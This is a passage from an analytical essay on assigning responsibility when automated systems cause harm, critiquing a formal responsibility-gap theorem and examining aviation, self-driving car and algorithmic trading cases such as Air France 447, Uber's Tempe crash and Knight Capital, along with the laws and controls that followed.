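She could also add a second agent that only checks the spelling on the order forms. The formula uses the autonomy of the least autonomous agent, so a spelling checker with a compound autonomy of 0.1 would bring the whole group below the threshold. Or she could stop correcting the ordering agent, which would remove the feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that systems without a feedback loop are governable at any level of autonomy. That is hard to believe of an agent that nobody watches, though it may be reasonable for their own example, in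 which officials review everything the AI systems produce before acting on it.

The definition of executive autonomy narrows the theorem's reach further. Even the lowest threshold is 0.5, so the theorem covers only agents that take more than half their actions outside what their supervisor would approve. Few firms would keep such an agent for long. The letting agency's agent, which made 10,000 good payments and one bad one, would have an executive autonomy close to zero. So the theorem does not apply to agents that are nearly always right, which are the ones people are most likely to trust.

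### From limited information to limited probability

Step 2 of the proof uses the limit on what the pharmacist can know about the agent to limit how probable she can think the shortage is. Tibebu and Shemtaga do this in their appendix with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Roughly, learning something that reveals little about an outcome can't change the outcome's probability much. The pharmacist's estimate can therefore be only slightly higher than the base rate, which is how often shortages happen anyway.

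The final bound then wrongly omits the base rate. If the pharmacy runs out of insulin on 95 days in 100, the pharmacist can predict a shortage with a probability of 0.95 without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. Her share could then be far above 0.28, so the proof fails for common outcomes. For rare outcomes, the cap may well be low, but largely because they are rare, as in the drunk driver's case.

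The agent's own share raises a separate problem. The appendix argues that an agent can't foresee the outcome either, because the outcome depends on how other autonomous agents respond to it. But the pharmacist's loop has no other agents, and people have no autonomy score in the model. Nothing in the proof therefore stops the agent from taking 0.72 of the responsibility, which would bring the total to 1. That would satisfy the axioms but help no one, because an agent can't answer to a forum. The same problem arises even in the hospital that Tibebu and Shemtaga call governable. No member of its loop can hold more than 0.825 of the responsibility, so the two AI systems must hold at least 0.175 between them.

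Step 1 leaves out the people who would otherwise be the best candidates for responsibility. According to the appendix, nothing an outsider does changes how the members of the loop behave, but this is true only if the outsider has no influence on any of them. The manager who set the agent's spending limit does have influence. Tracing leads back to people like her, but their share in the proof is zero by definition.

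### What the simulations test

Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran their model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, each with five people and five agents. They varied how densely the members were connected and drew the autonomy scores at random. No responsibility was left over in any group below the threshold, but some was left over in every group that was above the threshold and had a feedback loop.

The result was almost guaranteed, because Tibebu and Shemtaga calculated the leftover with the formula from the proof, 1 − *n* × (1 − compound autonomy), which is positive exactly when compound autonomy is above the threshold. A run like this can catch a programming error, and they say that it tests only "internal consistency". It can't show that the axioms are right or that the step from information to probability holds. It also can't show how many real systems are above the threshold, because nobody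 has yet measured these autonomy scores in systems that companies use.

### Partial shares, joint liability and audits

Tibebu and Shemtaga expect some readers to reject Completeness and accept that a little responsibility may go unassigned. They reply that this only moves the threshold. If the shares need to total only one half, the threshold for two members rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the pharmacist's loop, at 0.72, passes. They regard any unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance, and they point out that the law rejects partial allocation too. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm.

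That doctrine is better evidence against individual shares than for them, because two defendants who are each liable for the whole harm don't have shares that add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga partly accept this, since elsewhere they cite the doctrine as a precedent for what should replace individual shares above the threshold. They propose assigning responsibility to coalitions of members, by a method they leave to a later paper. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

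Otherwise, they say, an organisation above the threshold must reduce autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or stop tying responsibility to what each person influenced and foresaw. They illustrate the last option with a human overseer who receives a share of responsibility despite having no effect on the outcome, an example of what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

A weaker claim still holds despite the criticism. When an agent acts on information its supervisor lacks, and the two keep adjusting to each other, the supervisor can foresee less and an investigator will struggle to separate their contributions. An institution cannot always limit each person's responsibility to what she foresaw and also assign all the responsibility for an outcome.

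Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that no audit or transparency measure can solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. In their model, this is nearly true by definition. Suppose the pharmacist gets a live display of the forecasts behind the agent's orders, and the agent's epistemic autonomy falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Compound autonomy drops to 0.45, so each share can rise to 0.55, and the shares can now add up to 1. The agent can order as freely as before, but Tibebu and Shemtaga count the change as a loss of autonomy because the pharmacist knows more about the agent's beliefs.

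An audit log that the pharmacist reads the next morning can't improve the foresight she had the night before, so it can't raise a cap that depends on foresight. But when a patient asks why there was no insulin, she needs to know what the agent ordered and why, and the log may be her only reliable way to find out.

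## Accident cases: autopilots in aircraft and cars

Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades. After a crash, investigators use them to work out what the automation did, what the pilots could see and who was controlling what. Investigators can also trace causes back to a training syllabus or a design meeting years earlier.

Accident cases don't show how often such failures happen. Investigators start from a crash, so they rarely examine flights on which the automation disengaged and the pilots took over without trouble. Elish, whose argument about misplaced blame rests on accidents, acknowledges that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer overall. Car crashes have the same limitation. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, one of 40,901 deaths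 on US roads in 2023. These figures don't show whether the software drives more safely than people do, because they don't account for how far each drove or in what conditions.

Courts, not investigators, decide who is to blame for an accident, and they can reach a different view from the same evidence. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, notes that under European law its safety recommendations create no presumption of blame or liability.

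### The handover problem

An autopilot does the routine flying and returns control to the pilot when it meets something it can't handle. The better the autopilot, the less often this happens, so pilots get less practice and have less reason to keep watching. When they do have to take over, the conditions are already too hard for the software, and they may need several seconds to understand what is going on. Elish cites decades of research, including findings that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and that their skills fade without practice.

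Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. Its automatic throttle malfunctioned, and for several minutes the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not catch up with what was happening in time to recover. Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do something they cannot do reliably is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

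The rules can also hide a bad handover from autopilot to pilot. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the only failure on record is the pilot's. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and that rule hasn't changed for decades, while software has taken over more of the flying.

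A level 4 agent similarly calls on its user when it gets stuck, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can often stop and wait for help. An agent that is unsure about an invoice, for example, can hold it until Monday. The handover problem therefore applies most directly to agents whose work can't safely be paused.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers mostly blamed the operators, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have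 been minor. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they became a moral crumple zone because they also took the blame for problems with the instruments and the maintenance.

### Air France 447

On May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, near the maximum altitude it could fly at for its weight and the air temperature.

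An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal operation the A330's software prevents a stall whatever the pilots do, but it relies on airspeed readings from sensors called Pitot probes. Without reliable readings, the software switches to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection.

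The BEA reconstructed the last minutes from the recorders:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the probes. One copilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds", then starts reading out fault messages in a disorganised way. |
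| 2:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again. The aircraft has reached about 37,000 feet and is still climbing, though the second copilot has asked the first several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The first copilot sets the engines to take-off power and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:37 | The second copilot takes over the controls. The first takes them back almost immediately, without saying so. |
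| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The first copilot pushes the nose down. The stall warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

The original fault did not last much more than a minute on any of the speed displays, but in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range in which it could fly safely. The controls responded to the pilots throughout, so they could have saved the aircraft. The BEA concluded that they never understood that they were stalling.

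The aircraft's computers had changed modes because they detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the crew received no message about the disagreement. One message did show a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have made the pilots think that the danger was flying too fast, and pulling up would have been a natural response. The stall warning was also misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the stall had worsened. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned.

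Training hadn't prepared them either. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and knowing that the stall warning was coming. A few months before the accident they had also practised losing their speed readings, but without the many fault messages they faced that night.

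Other crews had behaved similarly. The BEA studied earlier flights that lost their speed readings while cruising and found that crews never seemed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The faults of two people do not easily explain a mistake that nearly every crew made. But those other crews survived, so the first copilot's long climb made a difference.

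The BEA's conclusions can support either reading. Five of the six events in its account of the accident are things the crew did or failed to do, but the BEA explains them partly by poor training, unclear displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". A typical CNN report mentioned the frozen probes early, but didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already known about the icing problem and was starting to replace the parts. Airbus's earlier publicity hadn't encouraged people to expect this kind of failure. A 1986 article about a previous Airbus model quoted an expert who said it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

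### The French verdicts

The pilots were dead, so the only remaining candidates for blame were two companies, Airbus and Air France. French investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against the companies in 2019, and an appeal court reinstated it in 2021. At the trial even the prosecutors asked for an acquittal, and The Independent reported that they held the pilots mainly responsible.

The court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023, though it found that both had been careless. The Jakarta Post's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2023) lists four acts of imprudence or negligence by Airbus, including withholding information from airlines, and two by Air France. But the court found "no certain causal link" between these faults and the crash, according to DW's *France* (2023). Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody can predict what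 a machine will do. In this case, several people had foreseen the danger, but the court held neither company criminally responsible because it couldn't be certain that better conduct would have prevented the crash.

The prosecution appealed, and a second trial ran from September 29 to November 27, 2025. On May 21, 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its summary of the faults, the court says that each one contributed to the deaths "indirectly, but certainly". It found that Airbus had:

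- failed to provide a message explaining the cause of the fault when it first appeared, although earlier incidents had shown the need for one;
- not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident;
- classed the loss of speed readings as "major" when the next category, "hazardous", would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft;
- been slow to tell airlines what it knew.

Air France had trained its crews poorly for this situation and had not acted properly on its pilots' reports of icing in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation.

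The appeal court's strongest argument is about training, since the pilots never recognised the stall and a practised recovery might have helped them. It is less clear that the missing message mattered. Within 11 seconds, the second copilot said that they had lost the speeds, but he didn't call for the corresponding procedure. A clear message might have prompted him to, but that is a judgement about what frightened people would have done, and the first court was not unreasonable to find it uncertain. The appeal court's view that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible", quoted in France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026), is also hard to reconcile with the BEA's account.

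The European regulator, which was not on trial, had reviewed the icing incidents and confirmed how serious they were, but decided not to make airlines replace the probes. The appeal court attributed this decision to Airbus's classification. Airbus and Air France had already decided to fit a different probe model, and they modified the first aircraft on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

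SNPL, a French pilots' union, welcomed the verdict and said it had always been unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, so the case was still unresolved 17 years after the crash. The fines come to less than €2,000 for each person who died, which is trivial for companies of this size. The families did get a public trial in which the companies had to explain themselves. The trial depended on a search of the Atlantic that recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres after 23 months.

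### Uber's test car in Tempe

The companies' part in the next case was at least as large, but prosecutors charged only the human operator. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

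The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her previous movements to calculate her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she was walking into the car's lane.

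The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such cases, to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. But the software didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time.

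The safety driver had spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down. Htin writes that she was streaming the television show *The Voice*. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to keep them attentive. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage.

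Htin presents the driver's distraction as a case of people's attention failing during passive monitoring. That explains why a driver might glance away or react slowly, but it doesn't fully excuse putting on a television show, which she could have decided not to do before setting off. Tracing therefore leads back to her, as it does to the drunk driver, and she is less innocent than the Air France pilots. It also leads back to Uber, which could have foreseen that some drivers would stop watching if they were left alone in a car for hours with nothing to do. A second person in the car or regular checks of the footage would have been an obvious precaution.

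The criminal law dealt with them very differently:

| | Safety driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Days after the crash | Tempe's police chief would not rule out charges | The police chief said that Uber would "likely not be at fault" |
| March 2019 | Still under investigation | A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability |
| 2020 | Charged with negligent homicide | Not charged |
| 2023 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation | Not charged |

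Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The prosecutor cleared the company eight months before the NTSB published its full findings about safety culture, so she decided without the best account of what Uber had done. Even with those findings, a criminal case would have been difficult, because no single Uber manager had done anything as easy to describe to a jury as watching television at the wheel. The French court could convict companies for negligence that contributed indirectly to a death. In Arizona only the driver was prosecuted, although the people who had removed the second operator and programmed the one-second delay had more control over the car than she did.

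### Tesla drivers and Tesla

Unlike the safety driver Uber employed to watch the road, a Tesla owner is usually a customer who paid for the software. Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving are driver-assistance systems, so the owner must supervise them at all times and remains the legal driver.

At first, prosecutors pursued the cars' owners. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. California charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter. This was apparently the first felony case in the United States against someone using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023, and Tesla faced no criminal charge.

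Civil juries can divide the responsibility. Also in 2019, a driver in Florida dropped his phone and reached down for it while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla pointed out that the driver had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and had let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

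In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal. The verdict held Tesla responsible for inviting the driver to rely on the car, even though he was mostly to blame. Other juries may divide the blame differently.

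Tesla has since settled cases that would have tested the same argument. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph, about 12 minutes after he switched on Autopilot. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury. The jurors would have heard that Elon Musk had said the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla argued that Martinez had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. It settled in September 2026 on confidential terms.

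Another settlement, reported in July 2026, ended the lawsuit over the pedestrian death mentioned earlier. In 2023, Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by blinding sun, and a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her. Her death led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, to open an investigation, which it stepped up in 2026. According to Claims Journal, the regulator found that in several crashes the system either failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly or warned the driver too late to react. This is the handover problem again, except that the software did not detect that it needed to hand over.

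The settlements compensate the families, who may have good reasons to want the matter closed. But they also let Tesla pay without explaining itself to a jury. In Bovens's terms, the company bears a consequence without the forum, here the jury, questioning it or passing judgement. Regulators can partly make up for this, since they can demand data whether or not a family has settled.

Sometimes the data point to the driver. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the driver told the sheriff's office an automated system was engaged. Avila's family sued him and Tesla within a week. In July the NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode'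 Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that this overrode Autopilot.

The driver may have sincerely believed that the car was driving itself, but the recorded data are much better evidence than his memory of a few terrifying seconds. The finding also shows why we shouldn't assume that every human operator who is blamed is in a moral crumple zone, since this driver seems to have had direct control of the accelerator. That doesn't automatically clear Tesla, because the Florida driver had also overridden the car with his foot. But the Florida jury had evidence that he was relying on the car to stop for him, and it is harder to see how overconfidence in Autopilot would lead someone to floor the accelerator on a residential street.

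### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

These courts all applied rules that treat the person at the controls as the driver or pilot, then asked whether anyone else was also at fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how a car drives if the government has authorised the car as self-driving. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on, even if it runs a red light. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

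The company's responsibility comes with duties it can carry out. It must keep the car driving as safely as a careful and competent human driver would, and give regulators the information they need to check this. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation, and giving them false or misleading safety information is a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate what caused an incident without assigning blame, much as the BEA does for aircraft. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

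The Act still allows handovers. An authorised car can issue a "transition demand" telling the user to take control, and she loses her immunity if she hasn't done so by the end of a set period. The period exists because people need time to take over, which Uber's software did not give its driver. Whether it is long enough depends on the details of each authorisation. A user who has been reading for an hour may get her hands on the wheel in a few seconds but still not know what the cars around her are doing.

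It also doesn't protect people who use driver-assistance systems. A British driver who relies on Autopilot is still responsible for the car, because Autopilot isn't authorised under the Act. The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead drivers into thinking it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. It aimed to put the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

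## Market cases: automated trading

Britain's Act will make a company answer for how its software drives, and trading firms already answer for how their software trades. Their programs place orders in fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each one, but the firm must still honour the trades and answer to regulators for them. Trading firms have been accountable in this way for decades, longer than any other industry that uses machines this fast.

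Most of these programs are much simpler than an AI agent. In May 2010 the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described how a large investor such as a pension fund uses one. The investor picks an algorithm from a drop-down menu, and the program divides a large trade into many small ones to get a good average price. The program has little discretion over how it divides the trade. But the investor is in much the same position as an agent's principal, because one human decision sets off thousands of actions that no person reviews.

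### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software failure on August 1, 2012, cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. It happened because a technician had missed one server in an update. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, traces the problem back nine years in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

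In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff were copying the code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed the eighth. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

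Between about 8:01 a.m. on August 1 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

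Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a huge position was building up. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account holding it collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts, didn't display the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

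In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, most of which it didn't own. It lost the $460 million on these positions.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The company also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

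The SEC penalised only the firm and did not name the technician, who could easily have become a moral crumple zone. It found that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server, and that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Nobody could have predicted this exact chain of events, but the risk that the router might send orders no customer had placed was specific enough to suggest a precaution. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders too.

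The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, mentioned only "processes" to comply with the rule. He didn't notice the error, and the report he relied on, which included certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar one. Better wording wouldn't have helped much, because none of the reviews behind the certificate had considered whether SMARS could malfunction. By signing, he became answerable for the controls without knowing the most important facts about them.

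The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A careless trading firm often loses far more in the market than it does to regulators, and Knight's parent company merged with a rival within a year of the trading loss. Someone who deploys an agent that sends spam has no comparable loss, because the harm falls on the people who receive it.

### The Flash Crash and the missing trader

Knight knew whose orders had caused the trouble, but nobody could at the time explain the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. To reconstruct what happened, staff at the SEC and the CFTC analysed data on over 19 billion traded shares, and the best prices for more than 7,800 securities at each exchange for each millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). They published preliminary findings after twelve days. The CFTC's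 *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the full findings to September 30, almost five months after the crash.

One reason for the delay was that no regulator had a complete record. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2012) that the only system for identifying the customers behind trades gave the date of each trade but usually not the time, and left out orders that hadn't led to a trade. Reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests to brokers, who might need days or weeks to respond. The same customer could also appear under different names.

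The full findings centred on a fund manager's sale of 75,000 E-mini futures, which began at 2:32 p.m. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index, and the sale was worth over $4 billion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the manager's algorithm, which kept its orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold more, even though few new buyers had arrived.

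CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Each firm could explain its own orders, but the crash came from how the orders affected one another. This looks like a responsibility gap, or at least an extreme case of the problem of many hands.

On April 21, 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept moving them so that they stayed at least three or four price levels from the best offer. Other traders would see the orders and think that someone wanted to sell heavily, but the orders were unlikely to be filled, and Sarao cancelled nearly all of them. This is a form of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. On the day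 of the crash, he had run the program for more than two hours before prices collapsed.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted the CFTC's allegations in a settlement described in the agency's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had already spent four months in jail and that prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats.

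He didn't cause the crash alone, and the CFTC alleged only that he had contributed to it. Still, the official account of 2010 left out someone whose conduct regulators later considered criminal. Missing records are a poor explanation for the omission, because the E-mini traded on a single exchange, which had all of his orders. WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'* reports that an official at the exchange had questioned some of his trades around the time of the crash.

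The law firm Hagens Berman says that its client, a whistleblower, prompted the case against Sarao. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, Sarao showed investigators how to recognise spoofing after his arrest, and the government used what he told them to reprogram its detection software. The evidence already existed, but the people responsible for examining it didn't know what to look for.

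### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, some were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and they stopped $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once without spotting the mistake. A final confirmation screen then showed a total value, and the trader went ahead.

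Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the trader's mistaken order, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, before the trader cancelled the order. The algorithm had sold less than 1% of the order by then because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day.

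The trader was a human in the loop who could have stopped the sale, and a more careful person might have done so. But people have little reason to think that any one warning in a list of 711 matters, and clicking past the list is a predictable result of approval fatigue. The FCA criticised the "poor design" of the controls and "ineffective" monitoring (The Independent, *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*).

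In May 2024 the regulators fined Citigroup and not the trader. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33,880,000 for failures that included breaking the PRA's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* reports that both fines were 30% lower than they would have been if Citigroup had not settled.

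### Limits that software enforces

A hard limit lets someone decide in advance, when she has time to think, rather than having to respond to a soft warning at the worst possible time. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires hard limits of any broker with direct access to an exchange. Before an order leaves, the broker's software must reject it if it would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate.

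Knight was already subject to this rule when SMARS failed. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the SEC found that the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Staff had to notice the problem themselves and took 45 minutes to stop it.

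How well hard limits work depends on the people who choose them. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of a plainly absurd order but let the rest through, because none of them rejected the whole basket. Still, an investigator can find out who set a limit, and why, much more easily than why a trader clicked a button at 8:56.

If the limits fail, a firm can use a kill switch to cancel its outstanding orders at once, but this can't reverse trades that have already gone through. Someone must also be willing to use it, and Knight's engineers understandably wanted to find the fault first. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. If those controls trigger automatically, nobody has to decide under pressure whether to halt the system.

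European rules are more detailed. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018, and a technical standard under it, RTS 6, covers algorithmic trading. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. These rules did not apply to Knight, but they cover failures very similar to its own.

| RTS 6 requirement | What the firm must do | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
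| Testing | Test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, away from the live market | Nobody retested Power Peg after moving its counter |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits on what a new algorithm can trade at first | No automatic limit stopped SMARS |
| Real-time monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem | The monitoring screen sent no alerts |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect |
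| Annual self-assessment | Review and validate algorithms and controls, with senior management's approval | Reviews never considered a fault in SMARS |

Citigroup was subject to Britain's version of these rules and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, so such rules don't prevent every accident. But they do change what regulators have to prove. The PRA had to show only that the firm's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at Citigroup could have foreseen a $444 billion order. This standard is close to the duty to prepare that Baum and colleagues place on an agent's principal.

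### From an order to a person

Financial regulators also want to know who was behind each trade. In the EU and Britain, firms send their regulator a report of each transaction, with codes identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. If several people or algorithms were involved in carrying it out, the firm must decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. A code for an algorithm doesn't directly identify a person, but RTS 6 also requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it.

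Since January 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has required some of the brokers' staff who build trading algorithms to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The rule covers people who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithm that trades shares, and those who supervise this work day to day. FINRA can then question them, fine them or bar them from the industry. The technician who missed Knight's eighth server would probably not have had to register, since copying code isn't designing it. That seems right, because registration should apply to people with real influence over what the software does.

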